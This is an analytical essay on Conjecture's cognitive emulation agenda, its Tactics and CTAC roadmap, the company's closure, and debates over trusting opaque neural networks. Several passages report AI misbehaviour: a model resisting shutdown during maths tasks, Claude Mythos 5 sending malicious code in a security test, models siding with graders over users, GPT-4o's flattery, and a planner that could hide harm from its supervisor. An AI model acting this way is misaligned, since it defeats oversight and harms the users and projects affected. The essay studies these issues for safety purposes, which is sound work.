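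Conjecture acknowledged in a footnote that careless or malicious users could still cause a disaster with a bounded system. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that such a system might be safe for people who obeyed a 200-page manual, but that it would need the same level of security as state secrets. He expected that removing the safety measures would often make the system more powerful, which would tempt people to remove them. He thought that if the system leaked onto the internet, somebody would do so and everyone would die.

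A CoEm could be safe without being aligned, but only if the people controlling it were careful. Conjecture presented it as a move from a world where disaster always happens to one where "it is possible to not blow things up". Leahy thought the current path led almost certainly to catastrophe, and on that view even fragile safety is a great improvement. Someone who thinks ordinary alignment methods have a fair chance would have less reason to accept a powerful system that obeys whoever steals it.

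Other readers disagreed about what more human-like intelligence would do for the world. One complained that it would add brainpower to the economy without fixing it, since companies would have the same motives as before. Another hoped CoEms could act as a digital police force that found and stopped rogue AGI, which might give people decades to work on alignment. To do that, CoEms would have to be a match for the rogue systems despite having deliberate limits that those systems lacked.

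### Arriving in time

Conjecture described CoEms as a "strongly constrained subspace of AI designs" and accepted that they would be a slower route to AGI. The constraint largely explains why they would be slower. Any CoEm capable enough to count as an AGI would be one of many possible AGIs, so building it can't be easier than building the easiest AGI. A company that accepts any working design can stop at the first one it finds, even if it isn't a CoEm.

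One commenter who liked the idea expected it to take 10 to 15 years, but expected ordinary machine learning to become catastrophically dangerous in about five. The commenter guessed that finishing in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars, while Conjecture had a handful of people and perhaps a few million dollars. These estimates may be far off, because the commenter treated the project as a kind of brain emulation, which it wasn't. Conjecture gave readers few figures to use instead. *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* asked how many technical researchers the company had and what share of its alignment work would go into the new agenda. The promised answers would have helped people judge how fast the project could move.

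When someone else wrote that the project was seven years too late, a defender cited the sequencing of the human genome. The first sequencing project took about ten years. A competitor started nearly seven years in with a different technology, and both finished at about the same time. A late project can therefore catch up, but the competitor did so because its method was faster, and Conjecture had said that its own method was slower.

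Another commenter asked whether Conjecture expected CoEms to compete with systems made by end-to-end training, in which developers train one large network to produce the result directly, and, if not, whether lawmakers would have to ban those systems. Conjecture did not answer either question in its post. Another critic called the post a list of "desiderata" without a "how", and found no reason for other developers to adopt the approach. Conjecture may have been prudent to keep the technical details from competitors, but this left readers with no evidence for premise 5.

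The best defence of the project works even if premise 5 is unlikely. One supporter argued that because nobody really knew how to do alignment, a proposal that was very different from the others and not obviously bad was worth pursuing, even if it would probably achieve nothing. Such long shots sometimes turn out extremely well, and few people work on them. This is a good argument for one small company to try cognitive emulation, but it gives no one else a reason to count on it working.

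Conjecture's plan makes more sense if somebody slows the competition down. According to one outside account of its strategy, CoEms were designed for a world where strong international rules would stop anyone from building a more competitive but unsafe system. This condition was not in the February post, but in June Leahy told Clearer Thinking that slowing AI down was very important and that he spent a lot of his time on policy. A later, machine-made profile published with an episode of The Jim Rutt Show quotes him as saying that "most technical AI safety work makes sense after a ban", and reports that he wants developers to prove an AI safe before they build it, as the builders of nuclear reactors must. Under such a rule, Conjecture would not have to finish a CoEm before someone else built an opaque AGI, because nobody could get permission to build one.

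## How Conjecture tried to build it

By February 2024 Conjecture had 20 staff and was working on cognitive emulation with its first business customers. Leahy (2024) wrote in *2 Years* that developers break a task into small building blocks, make each block reliable using ordinary software and language models trained further on computer-generated examples, and then combine the blocks to do harder tasks. He classed this as work on control, meaning building AI that does exactly what people tell it to do. He considered alignment, getting an AI to want what people want, a much harder, unsolved problem.

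Leahy claimed that a CoEm might be a worse poet than GPT-4 but would carry out ten simple tasks in order "every time, without failure or distraction". He also claimed that if it could do a task once, it could do it any number of times. He gave no test results to support this, and a convincing test would have needed many runs. If a system fails once in a thousand runs on average, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. So 3,000 perfect runs would be good evidence only that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and no number of runs could show that the system never fails.

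That December, Conjecture published a fuller plan, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), which described AI as a software problem. Leahy and Alfour used "cognitive software" to mean programs for jobs that a manager could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but that nobody could yet write as ordinary code.

Leahy and Alfour compared current AI development to work on Oracle's database, as described by an anonymous former employee. According to the employee, the database has millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands, so engineers who change one line have to run millions of tests to find out what they have broken. Leahy and Alfour thought AI developers were in a worse position, because Oracle's engineers can at least test one piece of code separately. Nobody knows how to do that with the parts of a neural network, and fixing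 one fault often causes others.

The roadmap had five phases, which overlapped in practice:

| Phase | Aim | State in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Make programs that call language models easy to write and run | The Tactics platform, open to early testers |
| 2. Language | Design a programming language for such programs | CTAC, usable but an early proof of concept |
| 3. Horizontal scaling | Cover more tasks of similar difficulty | Mostly a plan, with some unreleased debugging tools |
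| 4. Vertical scaling | Give the underlying model new abilities in a controlled way | "Highly speculative" research, with claimed progress |
| 5. Cognitive emulation | Write programs that reproduce human thinking | Some work done, but no design published |

Leahy told a reader that he was most confident in the first three phases. These were also the phases closest to ordinary software engineering.

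### Tactics and CTAC

Phase 1 began with a mundane problem. In almost two years of research, poor infrastructure had slowed Conjecture's staff down more than a shortage of ideas. Whenever they wanted to turn an experiment into a working application, they had to deal with databases, logins and servers. Tactics took care of these, so that a developer could set up an online AI service with a single line:

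`selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")`

The `$do` command sends the request to a language model and returns the answer to the program.

*Building an Infinite Craft clone with Tactics* (Alfour, 2024) describes a word game made with the platform. Players start with earth, wind, fire and water, and combine words into new ones until they reach "house". When a player submits two words, ordinary code checks that the player has already discovered both. The program then looks for a stored answer. If there is none, it prompts a language model for a word "in between" the two and stores the result for other players. In Alfour's first test, earth and wind made dust.

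Nearly all of this program is readable, including its faults. Anyone reading the code can see why the error message wrongly shows the first word when the player hasn't discovered the second. They can also see that the program stores fire plus water separately from water plus fire, so the two may give different words. But the code doesn't show why earth and wind make dust. That result comes from the model call, the program's one piece of Magic, and the surrounding code limits the call's effects by using the answer only as a word in a game.

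Alfour stored the answers partly because the model could respond differently to the same two words, which would be unfair to players. This is hard to reconcile with Leahy's claim that a CoEm that does a task once can repeat it without error. Storing an answer makes it repeatable even if it is wrong, and doesn't help with a combination that nobody has tried.

Conjecture designed a programming language for phase 2 called CTAC, short for "Cognitive TACtics". It was inspired by Ltac, a language for building mathematical proofs in the proof checker Coq. Ltac's `try` command attempts a step and restores the whole proof to its earlier state if the step fails. Most programming languages need a lot of awkward code to do the same. Leahy and Alfour wanted CTAC to have similar commands, including one that would stop a program for human review if its recent steps seemed to have gone wrong.

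Commands like `try` would be useful when a model call fails halfway through a job, but a program can only restore its own state and can't undo outside actions such as sending an email. The protection would be strongest if a person or a separate check had to approve those actions first.

Two other commands were still only ideas. A system would use `reflect` to examine the record of its recent run and write notes on it, and `reify` to turn such a record into a new program it could reuse.

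### Minecraft skills that people can read

Voyager, a research system built outside Conjecture, already did something similar to `reify`. It uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making things from them. GPT-4 writes short JavaScript programs, called skills, that control the game through a programming interface. New skills can call older ones, so a program for making torches can use an existing program for mining coal.

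Leahy and Alfour called this a "crystalline learning system" because it stores what it learns as separate pieces of code. The system gains abilities without changing GPT-4's weights, and a person can read the code for each one before allowing the system to use it. End-to-end training instead spreads a new ability across weights that nobody can read.

Suppose the coal program makes the character find the nearest coal, dig towards it and stop after collecting one piece. Someone reading the code can see this, and may notice that nothing prevents the character from digging through the wall of a house. But they can't see why GPT-4 decided to get coal next, why it wrote the program that way or what it would write in an unfamiliar situation, so the choice of what to program is still Magic.

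Under the roadmap, people can review such a system at three points. A reviewer reads the code before a run, someone monitors the run and can pause it, and a reviewer goes through the record afterwards to find out what happened. In the coal example, the first reviewer could catch the missing rule about houses. The monitor could stop the character when it reaches a wall, if the monitor recognises that the wall matters. The last reviewer could identify the line of code responsible, but only after the character had made a hole in the house.

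A hole in a Minecraft house is easy to repair, but Leahy and Alfour also considered a system that learned in the same way and could use the keyboard and mouse of an ordinary computer. They accepted that this system would be quite unsafe by default, with no limit on what it might learn or do. But they thought it would take little to make it manageable, because people could read its programs and measure their complexity.

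That seems too optimistic. A program's effects on an open computer depend on the websites, files and people it encounters, which a reviewer can't inspect in advance. Reviewing would also take a lot of time. If the system wrote 200 skills a day and each took five minutes to check, that would be almost 17 hours of work a day. Under the roadmap, AI would eventually do some of the reviewing, but if the AI reviewer is an opaque network, people would have to trust it too.

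Reviewing gets even harder if the code becomes disorganised, as Voyager's did. One run produced sensible skills like `craftChest` and `mineCoalOre`, but also `catchFiveFishSafely`, `mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe` and `mineFiveCoalOresV2`. A good programmer would write a single mining program and let the user specify the ore, the tool and the quantity. Writing a separate program for every combination of five ores, four tools and three quantities would produce 60 programs, and if they all contained the same mistake, someone would have to correct it 60 times. The "V2" in the last name suggests that GPT-4 had written a second version of an existing skill, in which case other skills might still be using the old one.

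Preventing this deterioration was the main problem of phase 3. One proposed remedy was to bring back measures such as cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a program. A program with three yes-or-no decisions, for example, scores 4. But all 60 mining programs could score well, because each is simple and the trouble comes from having so many. Leahy and Alfour recognised that developers would have to improve on the old measures. They also wanted better type systems, which catch some errors before a program runs, and debuggers that can go back to earlier points in a run.

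Conjecture had also built tools that examined the internals of a language model to help developers find out why a prompt had failed. For example, the tools could examine the model's attention patterns, which show how strongly it draws on each earlier piece of text. The tools were not ready for release, but they show that Conjecture still had a use for interpretability in 2024.

### Teaching a model one fact at a time

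Some abilities are hard to put into separate programs. A task may need to be done too quickly for a long series of steps, or may depend on a writing style that nobody can describe in rules. For these cases, phase 4 would change the language model itself. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it on more examples, and then check whether its test scores improve.

Leahy and Alfour wanted a more careful procedure, which they called "deliberate teaching". A developer would add one piece of knowledge, then check whether the model had learned it and how it had affected the model's other knowledge. If the addition had unintended effects, the developer would undo it.

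Suppose a hotel teaches its booking assistant that the pool closes at six. The assistant should then be able to tell a guest arriving at seven that it is too late to swim, but it shouldn't start saying that the gym closes at six too. The hotel can test what the assistant says about the gym, but not everything else that might have changed. To be more certain, the hotel would have to know how the assistant's network stored the new fact, which is a problem for interpretability.

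Existing models pose another difficulty, because nobody knows everything they have already learned, and reverse engineering them seemed hopeless to Leahy and Alfour. They speculated about starting with an "Empty Language Model", which developers would train only on patterns, without facts, before adding the facts a particular application needed. Developers would then know what information had gone into the model and what generalisations it had drawn, which the roadmap calls "cognitive provenance". The hotel's assistant might be able to write politely and work out dates, but know nothing about explosives because nobody had taught it about them.

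Patterns and facts may be hard to separate. A model can learn how English pronouns work from the sentence "The surgeon washed her hands", but it can also learn that surgeons wash their hands and that some are women. If developers removed every sentence that revealed something about the world, they might not have enough natural text left to teach the language. They could try invented sentences or artificial languages, but would then have to show that the patterns carried over to real language.

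Conjecture said that it could not afford to develop a true Empty Language Model. When a reader asked why it would be so expensive, Leahy replied that the obstacle was "literally compute and man-power". He could afford neither the computers to begin this kind of research nor a new team to do it. The reader doubted that the research needed large experiments, and suggested that a doctoral student with two graphics processors might make progress. Both may have been right, because an experiment with a tiny model could show whether facts and patterns can be separated at all, but not whether this works in a model large enough to be useful.

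Conjecture focused on fine-tuning existing models. It wanted to predict how a model would generalise from a set of facts or instructions, and to prevent it from learning unwanted things, such as human psychology from programmers' comments in code. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress and thought they knew "how to get all the way", but gave no experimental results.

Conjecture said least about phase 5, cognitive emulation itself. One milestone was to capture the tricks that mathematicians mostly teach each other in person, so that software could use them. Another goal was a teaching system that would learn from its students' questions while its builders came to understand the subject better. But almost two years after Conjecture announced the agenda, an explanation of what human cognition is and how to reproduce it still had "to wait for another day".

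A reader objected that leaving the hard part until last was risky, and that developers often make systems less readable to make them more capable. Leahy answered that developers who couldn't ensure a system would behave properly could choose not to build it. He accepted that getting people to make this choice was a governance problem. He also wrote that cognitive emulation was an agenda for staying below AGI, not for building it, though in February 2023 Conjecture had presented it as a slower way to reach AGI.

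### What became of the programme

The public demonstrations were simple games. One was Alfour's word game. *Build a Simple Game with Tactics!* (Edwards, 2024) explains how to make another, in which players have three lives and guess as many animals as they can. These games showed that Tactics could run small programs that called a model, but they didn't test human-like reasoning.

Conjecture also offered businesses a platform called Tactics. The company's undated product page, *Tactics*, advertised for partners and called the platform "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation". It promised advantages over both language models and agent software, and said customers could review every step of a process.

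The product page, the two-year review and the roadmap give no success rate, no comparison with another system and no result from the swap test that Conjecture had proposed. The company may have shown such figures to customers. Its infohazard policy, which covered information that might speed up AGI, could explain why it kept its methods private, but probably not why it published no success rate for processing invoices. Without published results, Leahy's claims of perfect reliability are very weak evidence that the method worked.

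Conjecture was also using up its money. According to Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a summary of official filings, the company had £2.86 million in the bank at the end of 2024, £4.8 million less than a year earlier. At that rate the money would have lasted about seven more months, but Conjecture kept going for longer, so it must have brought in more money or cut its spending. It had 21 employees, four fewer than the year before. Sid Black, one of the three founders, had resigned as a director in December 2023.

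In March 2026 Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, announced that the company was winding down. He left to become US director of ControlAI, which he had previously advised. ControlAI wants to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, as its *Superintelligent AI* explains. His move fits the roadmap, which assumed that people would choose not to build superintelligence and offered cognitive software as an alternative.

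Endole still listed Conjecture Ltd as active around the start of 2026, before Leahy's announcement. Companies can remain on the register after they stop operating, so the announcement is the better guide to what happened to the research. Conjecture, the company most committed to cognitive emulation, wound down without having published a working example. Start-ups can close for many reasons, so this doesn't show that cognitive emulation is impossible.

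### Agents in late 2026

In its July 2023 introduction, Conjecture said it would avoid autonomous agents, agent swarms, and end-to-end training of a system's behaviour. It planned to build a library of small, human-level programs for particular tasks, with a person involved in the process. It accepted that the result would be less powerful than superintelligence and considered this the purpose of the design.

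The more opaque approach has advanced quickly. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. No public demonstration of Tactics came close to work of that difficulty.

However, the agents failed at more than half of these tasks. If a project needed two such tasks and the failures were independent, an agent would finish both about 21% of the time. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. This is far from the reliability Leahy had promised, although nobody can compare the two approaches directly without results from Conjecture.

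Leahy had also predicted that reliability would sell, and called CoEm "the AI businesses actually want to buy". But the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, despite the agents' failures. OpenAI has its own reasons to use its products and doesn't pay list prices for them. Still, an unreliable agent can be worth using if people can easily check its work or have it try again.

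Checking an agent's results helps less when the agent does harm before anyone looks at them. In the July 2026 security test, Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project. A reviewer who read the code before it was sent would have had a chance to stop it. Conjecture's emphasis on review before a run addresses this weakness of autonomous agents, although the company never showed that its own systems could do comparable work.

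Ordinary agent software also combines model calls with code, often in a loop like AutoGPT's. Developers can add permission checks, keep logs and ask a person to approve risky actions. They can also write a fixed sequence of steps and use the model only for some of them, as Alfour did in the word game. Conjecture's approach differs partly in how much it relies on ordinary code. Leahy wanted to use as much of it as possible and keep the neural parts within narrow limits, whereas an autonomous agent leaves most decisions to the model.

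This works best when somebody can describe the steps in advance. An accounts department can write down how to check an invoice, but a researcher investigating a strange result may not know what to do next until the first experiment is finished. Conjecture's larger addition would have been control over what the model knows and how it generalises. Other developers could already copy the fixed steps and human reviews with existing tools, but neither they nor Conjecture had a practical way to make an Empty Language Model.

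## What the shift says about trusting opaque networks

Conjecture went on using language models as parts of its own systems, although nobody could say everything those models had learned. Its 2023 shift therefore can't have meant that it refused to rely on opaque networks for anything. It may have reflected one of three narrower beliefs:

- No research could ever give people good reason to trust a network trained in the usual way.
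- People could learn to understand these networks, but not before somebody builds a dangerous one.
- The companies now building the networks will not make them trustworthy, even if they could.

These beliefs support different courses of action. If trust is impossible in principle, interpretability research is a waste of effort. If the problem is too little time, the research is worth doing and somebody should slow AI development to give researchers time. If the companies are the problem, better techniques will achieve little until laws or public pressure make companies use them.

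### What Conjecture's founders said

Conjecture came closest to calling trust impossible in December 2024, when Leahy and Alfour wrote in the roadmap that "reverse engineering seems hopeless" for already-trained models. But they wanted to know everything such a model contained, so that they could tell exactly how each new fact changed it. A company deciding whether to let a model sort its invoices needs to know much less. Leahy and Alfour also wrote that networks are obscure to "our current methods of understanding", and compared them to the human genome. Doctors can read a patient's whole genome and recognise a few mutations with known effects, but they can't interpret most of the rest. The comparison suggests that the science of understanding networks is at an early stage and could still succeed.

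Other statements by the company are weaker still. Conjecture wrote on its home page, *Redefining AI Safety*, that a model's uninterpretable workings make its accuracy "difficult to trust". Its research page said there were "no known techniques" for making superintelligent systems safe, a claim about present knowledge and about far more powerful systems. In its February 2023 post, Conjecture also accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, so anyone who thought people could never trust a computation they didn't understand would have had to reject cognitive emulation too.

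In June 2023, Leahy told Clearer Thinking that the problem of understanding large networks was unsolved but solvable, and guessed that the greatest physicists could solve it in about ten years if they gave up string theory. For the time being, he could only shrug if asked whether ChatGPT was nice, because he would have to try it to find out what it did. He demanded more understanding of systems that could do more harm. He thought not knowing might be acceptable for a chatbot that sometimes said silly things, but not for a powerful agent that could write code, use the internet and manipulate people.

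In the same interview, Leahy made clear that he thought time was short. Nobody was organising a mass move of physicists into AI, and he expected a crisis within a couple of years. He thought that powerful agents would kill everyone, governments would slow AI down, or some laboratory would build a limited system that was safe in careful hands. In the roadmap, Leahy and Alfour explained why they expected understanding to fall further behind capabilities. Engineers usually have to understand aeroplanes better before they can build a faster one, but AI developers can make a model more capable by adding data and computing power, without learning anything new about how it works.

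Leahy's view of the companies was more mixed. He told Clearer Thinking that OpenAI's researchers were brilliant and had tried hard to stop ChatGPT from saying bad things, but that Twitter users had got around their work in about two hours. He blamed this on an unsolved scientific problem, not negligence. But he also expected companies to put their models into everything as fast as they could, because their market value depended on it, and he thought nobody would be able to switch the models off afterwards. He did not accept incentives as an excuse. He thought people could decide not to build such systems, and that governments should stop anyone who built them.

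Leahy and Alfour later added that opacity makes companies harder to hold to account. Suppose a social network's ranking program contained a line of code that lowered the popularity of an ethnic minority by 10%. A court could find the line, the person who wrote it and the managers responsible. If a neural network had learned to do the same, the company could blame the algorithm. This is a good argument for building readable systems and an equally good one for interpretability, since anyone who could find the equivalent of that line inside a network could also hold the company responsible.

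### Alfour's debate with Christiano

Alfour had already set out similar views in a written debate on alignment with Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The debate took place on 11 December 2022, about eleven weeks before Conjecture announced the new agenda. The transcript, *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, is good evidence of one founder's views at the time.

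Alfour was pessimistic because he thought AI companies were in a race to the bottom, people were bad at the kind of work alignment required, and the race left little time to improve. He compared alignment to psychology, sociology and philosophy, where researchers struggle to break big concepts into parts they can measure. Christiano thought alignment researchers could get much better feedback than researchers in those fields. For example, if a safety method depends on understanding a model's internals, alignment researchers can test whether they understand the internals of models that are not yet dangerous.

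Alfour worried that a network might start to represent its knowledge in a new way, and that existing interpretability tools would then stop working. If researchers found the direction a network uses for lying and trained the network to avoid it, the network might learn to represent lies in some other way that the tools miss. Christiano replied that researchers could study such changes as soon as they had the tools, and that developers probably wouldn't train models that way. He argued that if networks change their representations often, researchers will have plenty of chances to study the changes, and if they do so only once, Alfour should be able to explain when and why. Alfour conceded that the change need not come at the same time as a catastrophe, but he expected it to come "not early enough that we have enough time to study them".

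Christiano did not think people had to read a network's computation in order to trust it. He described a simple alternative:

1. One part of a model proposes a plan.
2. Another part of the same model answers questions about what the plan would do.
3. A person uses the answers to score the plan, and also scores the answers for accuracy.
4. Training adjusts the model so that both parts get higher scores.

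If the answers are good enough, a plan to disempower humanity gets a low score and training discourages it. Christiano saw two main ways this could fail. The evaluations might miss something bad, or the model might earn high scores only to pursue its own goals later.

Alfour imagined a supervisor that could judge plans up to a day ahead, and a planner that learned to plan years ahead. The planner could then propose something whose harm the supervisor couldn't see. Christiano asked why only the planner would improve, since both parts learned from the same data. Alfour worried more that the planner would become part of a larger system made up of the network, its tools and whatever it had written down, and that people would see less and less of the thinking that mattered.

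Christiano agreed that a network with only pencil and paper could in principle do some of its thinking outside the network, and that interpretability would not help much with this. But he objected that if today's AI is hard to align only because it will build or join a bigger system, Alfour still had to explain what makes the bigger system hard to align. Alfour replied that the bigger system could change very quickly, and that he did not know how to make sure AI became good at alignment before it became dangerous. Alfour's argument is close to Leahy's objection that an AGI would do much of its thinking outside the network, but it concerns what happens first rather than what is impossible.

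They also disagreed about how much companies would invest in alignment. Christiano expected 5 to 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected 1 to 5%, and thought it would be hard to tell alignment spending from public relations. Christiano estimated that concern about the risks would delay AI by three to six months if they were subtle, and by one to two years in a typical bad case. Alfour agreed, and gave much of the credit to people at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind who took the risks seriously. He was less hopeful about laboratory demonstrations of AI misbehaviour, because he expected people to say that an artificial test didn't count.

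### How much a change of agenda reveals

Conjecture may have changed its research without changing its views. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that the company followed a mission and was not committed to any particular method. He said it had done a lot of interpretability work at the start, but did not say that the work had failed.

How much the shift reveals depends on how likely it was for other reasons. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Conjecture's leaders had lost faith in understanding networks. If they had, the chance that they would change the agenda is 80%. If they hadn't, and nothing else was pushing them, it is only 10%. After seeing the shift, the observer should conclude:

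P(lost faith | shift) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

But if there was a 40% chance that money troubles or a need for focus would have led Conjecture to change course anyway, the 0.1 becomes 0.4 and the answer falls to about 0.67. These numbers are invented to show why the rival explanations matter.

Much of the public information about these explanations comes from *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, which two anonymous writers published in June 2023. They reported, without naming a source, that Conjecture had tried to raise a large funding round as an alignment research organisation from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, that the round largely failed, and that Conjecture then turned more towards venture capital. Conjecture confirmed in its reply that it had discussed its plans in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund,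 a charitable fund, and about 15 people who helped distribute such money. Leahy dated the first ideas for cognitive emulation to roughly the same time, so the fundraising and the new idea may have overlapped, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

Venture capital would have increased the pressure to sell something. In early 2023 Conjecture released Verbalize, a program that transcribes speech, and the critics estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products. Cognitive emulation also had more commercial potential than the polytope research, since customers might pay for software that did routine work reliably. However, Conjecture had intended to sell products from the start, and its first product ideas included interpretability tools. Investors who wanted quick revenue would also have had little reason to prefer a deliberately limited kind of AI that would take longer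 to build.

A simpler explanation is that Conjecture needed to focus. It had about 22 employees, and its leaders had decided in November 2022 to concentrate on a single agenda. That explains why they dropped most lines of work, but they still had to choose which one to keep. Choosing cognitive emulation is some evidence that they expected more from it than from the others.

The loss of researchers is probably the weakest explanation for the shift. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, many of the interpretability researchers, including Lee Sharkey, left after it. Their departures could have made the shift harder to reverse, but could have caused it only if the leaders already knew they were leaving. The two researchers behind the simulator work had left in late 2022, which may have encouraged the company to narrow its plans. Sharkey went on to do interpretability research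 elsewhere, so the new agenda evidently reflected the leaders' judgement and not that of everyone who had done the research.

### The anonymous critique and Conjecture's reply

The critics, one of whom was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, judged Conjecture's research from its public posts. They considered most of it worse than an average machine learning conference paper, with unclear assumptions and evidence that appeared cherry-picked. They called cognitive emulation incredibly ambitious, but found it hard to evaluate because Conjecture withheld the details. They also thought the company had grown too fast, noted that Leahy or the owners could overturn its infohazard policy, and advised people not to work there.

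One commenter objected that Conjecture had presented most of these posts as preliminary and had never meant them to meet conference standards. The commenter also knew several independent researchers who had changed direction because of the work on singular value decomposition and sparse autoencoders. The critics accepted this as a point in Conjecture's favour. It also suggests that the interpretability research was more useful to others than the company's leaders thought.

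The critics also questioned Leahy's reliability, partly based on the public record. As an undergraduate in 2019, he claimed to have replicated OpenAI's GPT-2, then publicly acknowledged serious mistakes in his evaluation. He also changed his mind more than once about whether releasing large language models was a good idea. These changes are a reason not to treat any one of his statements as a permanent belief, although changing one's mind about a new technology is not dishonest.

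More serious accusations are based on unnamed sources. The critics wrote that Conjecture had told investors it was more interested in products than it told the AI safety community, and that it had exaggerated its standing when talking to government officials. They withheld details to protect their sources, and accepted that readers might discount the claim about investors as a result. The commenter who had defended the research had heard from current or former employees that Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce existential risk. Neither side published evidence that would settle the disagreement.

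Conjecture saw a draft and called it a "hit piece". Its executives complained that the draft criticised outdated strategies and referred to private conversations too vaguely for them to respond. They also believed that most of it came from the confidential discussions of August 2022. The critics denied this and said that over 90% of it was based on public information and their own impressions, but they softened the tone and removed one reference and some details of Conjecture's growth plans. Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak, but thought the critics were turning a disagreement about strategy into an attack on its reputation.

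The reply also contains Conjecture's bluntest statement about the institutions, that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence "because they want to", not because investors or the market demanded it. It argued that anyone worried about a race should push for a ban. In the MIT talk three months earlier, Leahy had put more weight on poor incentives and a lack of coordination. A government could use money or liability rules to change the behaviour of companies that are only responding to incentives, but it would probably have to forbid companies that want superintelligence for its own sake to build it.

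If the critics were right about the investors, Conjecture's public statements about its beliefs deserve less weight. But Leahy and Alfour expressed broadly similar views in a technical debate, a popular podcast and a roadmap meant partly to attract customers. All three suggest they believed time was short, but not that they thought trusting opaque networks was impossible.

### Later views on understanding networks

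By July 2025 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had reached a similar conclusion about time. In the interview with Wiblin, he said he expected competition to push companies into deploying systems of human ability or beyond before researchers could understand them deeply. He thought people were wrong to expect a guarantee from interpretability or any other safety research, but that a moderately reliable way to find deceptive AI would still be incredibly helpful.

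Nanda wanted developers to combine several imperfect safeguards. Suppose three checks each catch 80% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, 0.8% (0.2³) of those actions get past all three, but if they all miss the same ones, 20% do. A check on a model's internals is therefore most valuable when it catches what testing the model and reading its written reasoning would miss.

One of Nanda's examples shows how an interpretation can create false confidence. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, as if the researchers had replaced the old fact. But when a user said they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. According to Nanda, the edit had drowned out the old fact with a much stronger one instead of deleting it. A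 company that tried to remove knowledge of bioweapons in a similar way might only hide it.

In another case, researchers at Google DeepMind investigated why a model appeared to resist being shut down while solving maths problems, and they did so without looking inside the network. They read its written reasoning and found that the model was treating finishing the problems as its first priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more, the resistance disappeared. This suggests that people can have some grounds for trusting an opaque network, although the method works only as long as the written reasoning is informative.

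In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) also rejected the idea that understanding neural networks is impossible. He argued that they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up on, because people built the networks and can observe every part of them. But he could not name a case where interpretability had clearly made AI safer. People noticed GPT-4o's excessive flattery from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and standing instructions. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on people and AIs trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for the longer term. Anthropic has since used interpretability in its safety investigations, so the field's record has improved.

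Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was more optimistic in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in 2025. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years interpretability could diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, much as an MRI scan diagnoses disease. He cited an experiment in which one team secretly gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He also acknowledged that the 30 million or more features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet might be only about 3% of the total, since he thought even a small model might contain a billion.

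Amodei's forecast of 2030 to 2035 is surprisingly close to Leahy's, since ten years from Leahy's interview is 2033. But Amodei also thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He hoped export controls on chips might give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. Even a two-year lead starting in 2027 would end in 2029, before the earliest date in his forecast. He considered partial progress valuable in the meantime, and Anthropic's goal for 2027 was to detect most problems in its models reliably, which is less than understanding them completely.

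The two men differed more about what companies should do. Amodei wrote that people could steer the technology's progress but not stop it, and he called for faster research and rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. Leahy thought the companies could and should stop. Amodei has a business to defend, and Leahy had a rival approach to sell, so each had a reason to favour the policy he recommended. Still, they agreed that companies may build extremely powerful networks before anyone can understand them, which is the fact that matters most for the belief about time.

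### Measuring misbehaviour from outside

Researchers can learn something about a network's goals without interpreting its internal computation. Pleasing a grader and helping a user usually lead to the same action, so researchers can't tell from a high score which goal a network has learned to pursue. But if they teach a chatbot that its grader prefers long answers, and a user then asks for a short one, the length of the reply is evidence of whose wishes the chatbot follows.

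If one model sided with the grader in 50% of such tests and another in 1%, opacity alone could not explain the difference, since both would be opaque. A company would have good reason to prefer the second model. But that model would still fail about ten times in a thousand runs, and a real job might create incentives that the test did not. The company would need to know why the model sided with the grader to predict what it would do in an unfamiliar situation.

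The UK AI Security Institute replayed the July 2026 security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. By measuring the model's behaviour, it could find out which changes to the scenario made attacks less frequent without fully explaining the network. That counts against the belief that nobody can learn anything reliable about a network they can't read. But the replays came only after the attack, which fits the belief that understanding will arrive too late.

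Companies won't necessarily act on better measurements. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 despite a test result it called moderately concerning. Still, Anthropic looked for such problems and published them, which is evidence against the belief that the leading companies will do nothing to make their models trustworthy. It doesn't show that they will do enough, or that they will hold back a profitable model when they haven't.

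### Opaque parts in a cognitive emulation

A cognitive emulation built from language models has part of the same problem. Even if a developer trains each model for one narrow task, as Conjecture proposed, an existing model may already have learned to give the answers its graders prefer.

Suppose a developer trains a component to check expense claims and explain its decisions, rewarding explanations that an auditor accepts. The component might learn to write whatever auditors find convincing. Ordinary code around it can stop it from paying anyone or sending an email, but can't distinguish sound explanations from merely persuasive ones. The design therefore limits what the component can do, but doesn't make its judgement more trustworthy.

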